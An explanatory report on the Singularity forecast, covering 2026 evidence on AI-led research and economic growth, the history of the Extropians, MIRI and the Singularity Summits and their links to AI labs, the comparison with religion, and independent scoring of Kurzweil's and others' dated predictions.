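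People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, but afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then and may no longer slow programmers down, but the trial shows why a company's impression of its own speed is not enough to establish how much AI has helped.

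The share of the work that AI leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and this fast rise is the best evidence for an explosion. But it doesn't measure what that work achieves or whether each improvement leads to more than one other, which is what Yudkowsky's strong claim concerns. Even if AI led all the research, progress could still slow down if each discovery was harder than the last.

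Clark does not appear to think that AI already designs its own successors. In a public conversation recorded by Wisdom of Crowds, he said that it might start to do so this decade and, when pressed, named 2028. His claim that the Singularity "has now begun" therefore fits a broad acceleration of science better than Good's intelligence explosion.

### The economic test

The world economy had not made the jump that Hanson describes. The IMF put growth at a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate the economy doubles in about 22 years, longer than the 15 years Hanson gave for the industrial era. In the United States, output per hour worked grew by between 2 and 3 per cent in 2025, faster than in most of the previous twenty years but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000.

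Most of these figures come from before the Collisons' starting date, and statisticians often revise recent estimates. But a jump of Hanson's size would be hard to miss. TVN24 reports that officials at the meeting where Clark spoke discussed AI as a source of growth that might partly offset high energy prices. They also worried that technology shares would crash if AI raised productivity less than investors hoped.

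Clark's economic scenario implies much slower growth than Hanson's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme case in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that this sounded absurd. Output would grow by about 9 per cent a year over four years, far faster than usual for a rich country. At that rate, it would double in nearly eight years, about 90 times the longest doubling time Hanson expected.

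Hanson's theory allows for a delay. He compares the tasks people do to land and the tasks machines do to a rising sea. While the water is low, each rise covers a few jobs and makes many of the others more valuable, so growth stays ordinary. If much of the remaining land is a plateau, one more small rise could flood most of it.

An ordinary growth rate in 2026 therefore does not rule out a jump a few years later. If the jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, Hanson expected the economy to begin doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. By late 2026 there was no clear sign of that departure.

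Quiggin thinks AI is more likely to transform a few fields than to take over the whole economy. Progress on this scale could fit Clark's description of faster science without producing a jump in Hanson's sense.

### The prediction horizon and Kurzweil's date

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), so 2026 falls near the end of his range. The closest example of what he had in mind comes from mathematics. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that people may need months or even years to understand the proofs.

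Mathematicians can still judge this work, however. They can check proofs they could not have found themselves, and computers can check proofs written in a suitable formal language. Vinge's horizon concerns a whole world shaped by minds that people cannot understand. A single field producing results too quickly for people to read is a much smaller change.

The people who claimed to have passed the horizon kept making predictions. In a 2025 essay, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and forecast that AI would have original insights in 2026 and robots would do useful physical work in 2027. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", then told economists what to expect from science and estimated that governments had only a few years to prepare. Such forecasts may be right, but someone who thinks they are worth making does not accept Vinge's strong claim.

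None of these declarations meets Kurzweil's definition, which requires people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. He still expected that to happen in 2045, and the machines he thinks it requires did not exist in 2026. But he describes the Singularity as the end of a long transition, and he wrote in 2005 that people were already in the early stages of that transition. He could therefore agree in 2026 that it was under way without changing his date.

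## How the idea spread, and the charge that it is a religion

Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose leaders both spoke of the Singularity in 2026, have direct ties to a small movement that took up the idea in the 1990s. Its members started an institute, ran conferences and introduced researchers to rich investors. Some also described the future in religious-sounding language, and critics have used this against the forecast ever since.

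### The Extropians and the word "Singularitarian"

The Extropians were a group based in California who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Max More, the philosopher who later opposed Joy's call for relinquishment, co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists life extension, AI, space development and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) among the Extropians' interests. It has separate entries on what the Singularity is and when it will occur. Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky joined the group's mailing list, where members argued over Vinge's ideas for years.

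In 1991 an Extropian called Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky later asked him for the word and, at 20, redefined it in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to mean someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence "and who works to that end". Kurzweil used the word more loosely in 2005, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. His definition could include someone who dreads the event and does nothing about it.

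### The Singularity Institute

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring the Singularity about. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

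Yudkowsky had assumed that a mind far more intelligent than a person's would also be more ethical. If so, it would be safe without special precautions, and any delay would only lead to more deaths. In a 2001 revision of his *Principles*, he still thought that superintelligent "probably" meant super-ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would look like kindness to people. By 2003 he had concluded that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without having goals that people would want.

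*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Safety therefore seems to have been part of the plan almost from the start, and what changed was how difficult Yudkowsky thought it would be.

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and became one of its main backers.

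### The Summits, Singularity University and Google

In May 2006 Kurzweil, Thiel and the institute launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, at Stanford University. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had come out eight months earlier, and he was the main attraction. The organisers also invited critics, including Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Kurzweil later joined the institute's board. *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists him as a director, with Thiel, Aubrey de Grey and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as advisers.

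In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur best known for the XPRIZE competitions, started a more commercial venture called Singularity University at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It awards no degrees. It sold short courses to executives and taught students how to apply fast-improving technologies to problems such as poverty and disease. In 2012 the institute, which had come to fear the Singularity, sold the Summits to the more optimistic university. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its own name in 2013 and became MIRI.

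Kurzweil's job at Google also came from a search for funding. In 2012 he asked Larry Page, one of Google's founders, to invest in a company he wanted to start, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. The appointment made Kurzweil more respectable, but it does not support the dates he predicted, because Google hired him to work on language software.

### Links to today's AI laboratories

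Kurzweil directly influenced Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. In the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg tells Patel that he formed his views around 2001 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for decades, so finding learning methods that could use them would become increasingly valuable. He reasoned that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2011, his average estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2028. Legg's reasoning describes what happened better than Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain.

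DeepMind also found its first big investor through the Summits. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Demis Hassabis's talk at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, where the company's name first appeared in public. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article, and most of its 25 sources spoke anonymously.

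Hassabis later confirmed the main point. According to Business Insider, he told the New York Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about why the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives £1.4 million, roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Podcast notes from DeepMind (2019) also mention that chess helped Hassabis get funding.

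Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis adds Yudkowsky to the story. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, says that Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews. Millicosm's *Book Review* recounts that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and that Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. If this is right, Yudkowsky, who already feared that such machines could destroy humanity, helped one of the first companies that set out to build them get funding.

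The links extend to OpenAI and Anthropic. Thiel was among OpenAI's first backers in 2015. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to Yudkowsky's institute, acquired about 1 per cent of DeepMind through his investment fund and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Legg told Patel that he had known Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, since about 2005, and that they had talked on and off about safety.

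These accounts show that the movement supplied ideas, money and introductions, but not that the laboratories would never have existed without it. Legg thinks DeepMind may have sped up progress a bit, but that others would soon have made many of the same advances. The vocabulary has lasted, and Hassabis repeated his foothills metaphor in June 2026 at an event hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

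### Why one forecast led to two programmes

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree that machines will probably overtake people this century and that little else will matter as much. But Kurzweil expects people to gradually absorb AI into their own minds, leaving no separate group of machines to fight. Yudkowsky instead expects machines to have their own goals, and thinks they may improve too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

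Each view leads to a different attitude to delay. About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.3 billion. On the very generous assumption that strong AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.3 billion). Someone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that should never want to wait, while someone who expects extinction by default should accept decades of delay if researchers could use the time to make the machines safe. MIRI expects extinction by default and now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the problem.

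The same division exists within the movement. Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at MIRI according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), published a post in 2010 called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He objected that nobody had made a careful case that advanced AI would almost certainly end the human race unless its builders could prove it safe. He later debated the danger with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who shares the institute's fears.

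Similar arguments divided the people with money. *Ego, fear and money* by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) opens at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Musk and Larry Page argued over whether machines would threaten humanity. By Musk's account, Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Hodson reports that Thiel told the 2009 Summit his greatest worry was that the Singularity would take too long. In a 2025 lecture, Thiel compared the Antichrist to a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". According to Gizmodo, he meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose career he had helped to fund.

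Kurzweil is an optimist, but he takes the dangers seriously. He sat on the institute's board while its staff were warning about extinction, and his 2024 book has a chapter called "Peril". In a 2014 article for Time, he argued that people have a moral duty to pursue the benefits of AI while controlling its dangers. He also found it reassuring that AI was already in the hands of billions of people rather than one or two powerful groups. His hope that people and machines will be on the same side is harder to defend now that he expects strong AI to arrive before the two merge.

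### The charge that the Singularity is a religion

The novelist Ken MacLeod popularised the joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan made the charge seriously in 2008, when he called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he mentions Yudkowsky alongside Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan also admits that an earlier interview went badly because he had wrongly assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

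Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the books of Moravec and Kurzweil share a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: people feel trapped in a flawed world and expect to enter a perfect one soon, in new and better bodies. Geraci also argued that the books' promises helped AI researchers gain prestige and funding.

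In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray groups Kurzweil with Victorian investigators who tried to contact the dead and Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body, at least one of whom hoped that science would eventually resurrect people. Most of the book is about these two earlier groups. Gray thinks they all wanted science to provide the escape from death that religion had promised.

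More recent critics worry about the believers' power. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker describes an ideology of technological salvation. He thinks it appeals to technology billionaires because it treats every problem as technical and justifies endless growth. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that Extropianism, Singularitarianism and several related movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build AGI.

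These critics may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the story is structured like a religious one, that believers have religious motives, or that the forecast is false.

### The shape of the story

The claim about shape has the best support, although the match is incomplete.

| | Ancient apocalypses | The Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Present life | Evil powers rule and the faithful suffer | Bodies age and brains are slow |
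| Turning point | God ends the present age, usually soon | Machines overtake people within decades |
| New bodies | God raises the dead | Nanobots rebuild the body and computers store the mind |
| Judgement | God rewards the righteous and punishes the wicked | None |
| Who brings it about | God | Engineers |

Yudkowsky's *Principles* could illustrate most of the table. One principle, "Apotheosis" (becoming a god), raises the possibility of "life without bound, without end" for every human being. But he did not promise it, and he accepted that the machines might instead break people up for their atoms. He also ruled out a judgement day. The principle of "Globalism" requires a Singularitarian to want the Singularity for everyone, and he expected forces so powerful that differences in belief between people "wouldn't raise a blip".

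The resemblance to religion also varies from author to author. Kurzweil expects the universe itself to "wake up" as intelligence spreads through it, which is close to a religious vision. There is no promise of salvation in Hanson's forecast that the economy will double every few weeks, or in Solomonoff's equations.

### The motives of believers

Yudkowsky expected some believers to have religious motives and tried to keep those motives out of the work. He insisted that the Singularity was a "natural, non-mystical" event, and said people could identify it with Armageddon if they kept quiet about it and did not let the belief affect the engineering. At least one engineer, Anthony Levandowski, was open about such motives. He had worked on self-driving cars at Google, and in 2015 he registered a church to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI.

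Kurzweil denied in 2005 that he was looking for a substitute for faith, and said that he began studying trends to time his inventions. That is probably true, but it doesn't exclude other motives. He has kept boxes of his father's papers for decades, and he and his daughter Amy built a chatbot from his father's writings, which she describes in a 2023 memoir. In the documentary *Transcendent Man*, he answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

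This is good evidence that grief and the fear of death matter to him, but weaker evidence of a religious motive, because people without religion also want their parents back. Many doctors choose their speciality after losing a relative to a disease, and nobody thinks this makes their research wrong.

One version of the claim about motives can be tested. If forecasters were mainly hoping to be saved, they should tend to predict human-level AI shortly before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly called this tendency the Maes-Garreau law. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked it in 2012 against a collection of dated AI forecasts and did not find the pattern. Kurzweil has changed his predicted date for longevity escape velocity, and it has always fallen within his likely lifetime, but one person's predictions cannot show a tendency among forecasters.

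A wish to be saved also doesn't explain Yudkowsky's views well. He began by hoping for endless life but came to expect that everyone would die, a conclusion he had strong reason to avoid.

### Whether a religious origin makes the forecast false

Where a belief came from does not decide whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled the creation story in Genesis. In 1965 astronomers announced that they had detected faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most of their colleagues accepted that the universe had begun roughly as Lemaître described.

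A believer's motives do affect how much weight their opinion deserves. Suppose someone puts the chance that strong AI is near at 20 per cent, then hears an expert say it is near. If the expert would say this 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false, the chance rises to 43 per cent. If the expert wants strong AI so badly that they would say it is near 90 per cent of the time either way, the chance stays at 20 per cent. It does not fall, because wishful thinking can make testimony worthless but cannot make it evidence against the forecast.

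A better argument from critics is that people have predicted the end of the present world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, so the next such prediction will probably be wrong too. This is unconvincing because the Singularity resembles those predictions in its story but not in its evidence. Most of them relied on scripture or revelation, while Kurzweil relies on trends in technology, which other people can check. An apocalyptic story can also be partly right. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a war fought with "atomic bombs" is followed by a peaceful world government. Atomic bombs were used in war 31 years later, although no world government followed.

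Besides comparing the idea to religion, Horgan and Becker raise objections that bear on whether the forecast is true. Horgan argued that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how the brain encodes information, and Becker argues that exponential trends always end. The strength of these objections doesn't depend on whether Singularitarians are religious or afraid of death.

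## How accurate the forecasts have been

Kurzweil counts 86 per cent of his forecasts for 2009 as correct. Other people have scored his forecasts at between 7 and 42 per cent. They sometimes disagree with him about which machines existed, but more of the gap comes from how each judge read his wording and treated near misses.

### What makes a forecast possible to score

A forecast is easiest to score if it names an event, a date and a test that both sides accept in advance. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as one that needs no rewording. Even so, he and Kapor had to agree on detailed rules before betting on it.

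Most of his forecasts are less precise. In 2005 he said that computers would disappear as distinct objects by 2010, with displays in people's glasses and electronics in their clothes. This was false if he meant it literally, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if he only meant smartphones and similar devices, it had already happened when he said it.

The score also depends on how a judge divides the text into forecasts. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 people would use intelligent roads, mainly for long journeys, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He was right only about local roads, so a judge could count this as one wrong forecast or as one right and one wrong. Many of his forecasts also depend on the same trend, such as faster chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together and provide less evidence than the same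 number of independent forecasts would.

Easy forecasts also raise a score, so a raw percentage is a poor guide to how useful a forecaster is. Someone who makes 40 safe forecasts and gets 36 right scores 90 per cent. If they also make 20 bold ones and get two right, their score falls to 63 per cent. In *futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 per cent, largely because Caplan makes cautious forecasts and bets against people who make wild ones.

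Kurzweil rarely attached probabilities to his forecasts. If he had, people could check whether the events he was surest of came true most often.

### Kurzweil's review of 2009

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed all 147 forecasts for 2009 that he found in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He put them in four categories:

| Kurzweil's verdict | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
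| Entirely correct | 115 | 78 per cent |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8 per cent |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12 per cent |
| Wrong | 3 | 2 per cent |

Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for forecasts that he expected to come true within the next couple of years. He justified the category by saying that the book made forecasts for whole decades, and that his critics had expected the events to come decades or centuries later, if at all. If these 12 forecasts were not counted as correct, his score would still be 78 per cent, so the category explains little of the gap between his score and those given by other judges.

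One of Kurzweil's examples is his forecast that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second. IBM was building a machine that fast for 2012, so he considered the forecast only a few years off, while a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". In late 2010 the fastest computer had about an eighth of the power he had forecast for 2009. If computing power doubles every year, an eightfold error is a delay of three years. Both descriptions are accurate, but the delay matters more to someone who wants to know when such a machine will exist.

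Forecasters often give themselves high scores. The futurist Andy Hines, in *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, rates 66 per cent of his own forecasts for 2025 as correct and another 22 per cent as essentially correct, almost the same total as Kurzweil's. Luu mentions another futurist who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers who commented gave him zero. The programmer Steve Yegge, however, marked his own forecasts lower than Luu did.

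### Independent scores

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the largest independent reviews. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from Reddit and LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false.

The volunteers' instructions appear in *assessing kurzweil the gory details*. A forecast counted if it had come true in the United States by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two years' grace. The volunteers gave no credit for ambiguity and did not mark down obvious forecasts. They also had to ask whether someone who believed the forecast in 1999 could have profited from it, which kept them from reading in a meaning that nobody would have seen at the time.

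The first group judged 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated them more harshly. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, lists 105 statements, which each volunteer received in random order. Thirty-four people took part, and 24 of them rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

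Luu judged a different set of forecasts by himself. He used a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's partner in Singularity University, had cited as evidence for the 86 per cent figure. The list included forecasts from several books, due between 1985 and 2019. Luu found four correct out of the 59 he could rate. Counting three borderline items he had left out as correct would raise this to seven out of 62.

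| Judge | Forecasts for | Items | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Luu | 1985–2019 | 59 | 7 per cent | 93 per cent |

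Luu also criticises Armstrong for adding up all the individual votes, so that "12 per cent true" means 12 per cent of the votes were "true". If the votes on each statement are averaged and rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only three of the 105 statements for 2019 are rated true. Luu calls the vote total meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That is too harsh for the 2019 panel, in which most people judged every statement, so the total is close to what a typical volunteer thought. His objection is stronger for the 2009 panel, in which each statement received only about three votes and one person cast nearly a third of all the votes, but Armstrong got almost the same result when he gave each volunteer equal weight.

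Kurzweil's best reply to the panels is that volunteers may not know what technology exists. He had forecast that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and many people would not have known that some camera sensors already used them. But ignorance cannot explain all the disagreement. In the same review, Kurzweil cites analysts who expected one leading type of three-dimensional chip to make up only 6 per cent of the market by 2015, which few people would call common.

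Luu's rules lower the score. He left out Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He accepted that it was technically true, but he considers raw calculation speed a poor measure of a computer. Kurzweil's method is best suited to forecasts of that kind. Luu also counted a forecast as wrong if any part of it failed. Kurzweil said that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process like natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019. He was right about neural networks, whose wide use few people expected in 1999, but Luu gave him no credit because genetic algorithms remained a minor technique.

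### Three forecasts under two sets of rules

Kurzweil and Luu both discussed the following three forecasts. Luu worked from Wikipedia's summaries, so the wording he judged differs slightly from Kurzweil's.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's view | Luu's view | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to books | Essentially correct, since people wear small music players with screens | Wrong, because only the book-sized ones existed | Whether every size has to exist |
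| Displays in glasses project images to the eyes | Correct, since some soldiers and consumers had them | Wrong, because pilots already used similar displays in 1999 | Whether a few users are enough |
| Telephones translate speech between languages | Defensible, since popular apps appeared in late 2009 | Wrong, because translation was still hopeless in 2010 | Whether the product has to work well |

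Luu's verdict is closer to how a reader in 1999 would have understood the first forecast. A music player clipped to a shirt is not a computer the size of a ring, and Kurzweil's original wording also required a high-resolution display.

Kurzweil argues that he never said display glasses would be common. That reading makes the forecast correct but almost useless, because predicting that a few people will use something adds little if a few people already use it. The forecast would probably fail Armstrong's profit test, since someone who invested in display glasses in 1999 would have waited more than ten years for a large market.

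The telephone forecast came closest to success. Luu judged the version in Kurzweil's 1990 book, set for the early 2000s, while Kurzweil defended his later version, set for 2009. Translation on phones became useful in the following decade. Scoring the forecasts by how late they were would put this one well ahead of the other two, but a simple count of right and wrong treats all three alike.

### Computing, medicine and daily life

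Neither Armstrong nor Luu published separate scores for each field, but the results for individual forecasts suggest that Kurzweil did best at predicting what computers would be able to do. His 1990 chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Several of his forecasts about speech recognition and translation also came true, though usually late.

He did worse on the materials inside computers, such as the carbon nanotubes that he expected to be standard in chips by 2019.

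Kurzweil's forecasts for medicine were much further off. Luu notes that in 1999 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be over 100 by 2019 and about 120 by 2029. In the United States it was about 79 in 2019. One medical forecast that Luu accepted, that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019, required only that an existing trend continue slowly. Kurzweil has also changed his date for longevity escape velocity several times.

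Daily life changed less than Kurzweil expected. Armstrong's 2019 panel agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of them false predictions about virtual reality or artificial touch. One was that people would sometimes be unable to tell whether a visitor was physically present or a projection. Kurzweil also expected that by 2019 computers would do most of the driving and paper books would be almost obsolete.

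One reason for the difference is that a technology changes how people live only if they want it and can afford it. Kurzweil forecast that most teaching and most business meetings would be held remotely by 2019. The technology existed, but people mostly preferred to meet in person. In 2020 the pandemic, rather than accelerating returns, made both forecasts true in many places.

His economic forecast for 2009 fared similarly. The New Atlantis singles it out from a Forbes review by Alex Knapp, who found most of the 2009 forecasts wrong. Kurzweil had said that cheaper computing would bring continued growth and falling prices outside the computer industry. American consumer prices did fall slightly in 2009, but mainly because oil had become cheaper during a severe recession. Judging the forecast by prices alone would credit him for a fall that his theory did not explain.

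Armstrong and Sotala suggest another reason by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". People can forecast grind fairly well, because it is steady work by many engineers whose individual successes and failures average out. They are much worse at forecasting when someone will have an insight, a new idea that a problem requires. Faster chips came mostly from grind, while a treatment for ageing may need several discoveries that nobody has made.

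No single correction to Kurzweil's dates fits his record, since chess came on time, translation was some years late and life expectancy has hardly moved. Some readers of the 2019 results wondered whether he was right about events but too early. Strong AI would arrive in 2039 if his 1999 forecasts were all ten years early, or in 2059 if everything took twice as long as he said.

### The dates for superhuman machines

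The older forecasts of machines that match or surpass people are easier to compare, because most of them have dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2001 | Missed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | The "infinity point" comes about 11 years after human-level artificial researchers become cheap | The starting condition has not clearly occurred |
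| Moravec | 1988 | A personal computer has the power of a human brain by about 2030 | Reached early, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec | 1999 | A robot has human intellectual abilities by 2040 | About 13 years left |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence exist within 30 years | Missed, on most definitions |
| Vinge | 1993 | He would be surprised if it happened after 2030 | About four years left |
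| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines reach human level by 2029 | About three years left |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity comes in 2045 | About 19 years left |

Computers reached the power that Moravec thought a robot would need to match a person, well before engineers could build such a robot. A graphics card costing about $1,000 reached his 1988 estimate of the brain's power by 2019, more than ten years ahead of his date. He later raised the estimate tenfold, and $1,000 probably bought that much power by the end of 2024. By 1999 he expected robots to pass through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before they matched people in 2040.

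Good's forecast is the clearest miss in the table. Vinge's is less clear, because companies in 2023 already had the type of neural network that later models used, and someone could argue that this was the means he predicted. That reading would make his forecast nearly impossible to prove wrong, since the means to build something often exist long before anyone recognises them.

### Twenty years away

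People often joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 included some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

The forecasts differed widely, often by 50 years or more. But 34 of the 95 (36 per cent) gave a date 16 to 25 years after they were made, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by other people. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala thought a date about 20 years away might appeal to forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their careers.

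They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the supposed tendency to expect AI just before one's own death, which Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have fallen that close by chance if the gaps had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, so the data give the law little support.

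Kurzweil roughly fits the pattern of forecasters expecting human-level AI near the end of their own lives. In 1999, he predicted it for 2029. An American man his age could then expect to live until about 2026. But he does not fit the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away, because he has kept his date, now about three years away, instead of moving it to 2046.

The study's best-known conclusion turned out to be unsupported. Armstrong and Sotala had written that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that knowing about AI did not help. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, found that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction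 in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what the codes he had used for the data meant.

The separate figures for experts and non-experts are therefore unreliable, but the combined figure of 36 per cent does not depend on who was classed as an expert. Its weakness is that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. The database counted a 1970s survey of computer scientists as one forecast, although it covered many more people than made individual forecasts at that time. Most of those scientists correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive until after 2014.

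### 2029 among current forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Metaculus has two main questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language tests, and play an old video game. The harder one requires a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, good results on difficult questions and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model car. In its July 2026 list of questions, Metaculus gave forecasts of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

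The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, set a higher standard for AI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asking when it would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions.

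AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. Researchers asked in 2023 about every occupation instead of every task gave a date of 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

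| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passes the easier set of tests | 2028 |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | Does anything a person can do | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passes the harder set, including a physical task | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | Beats the top tenth of professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
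| AI Impacts, 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Does every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

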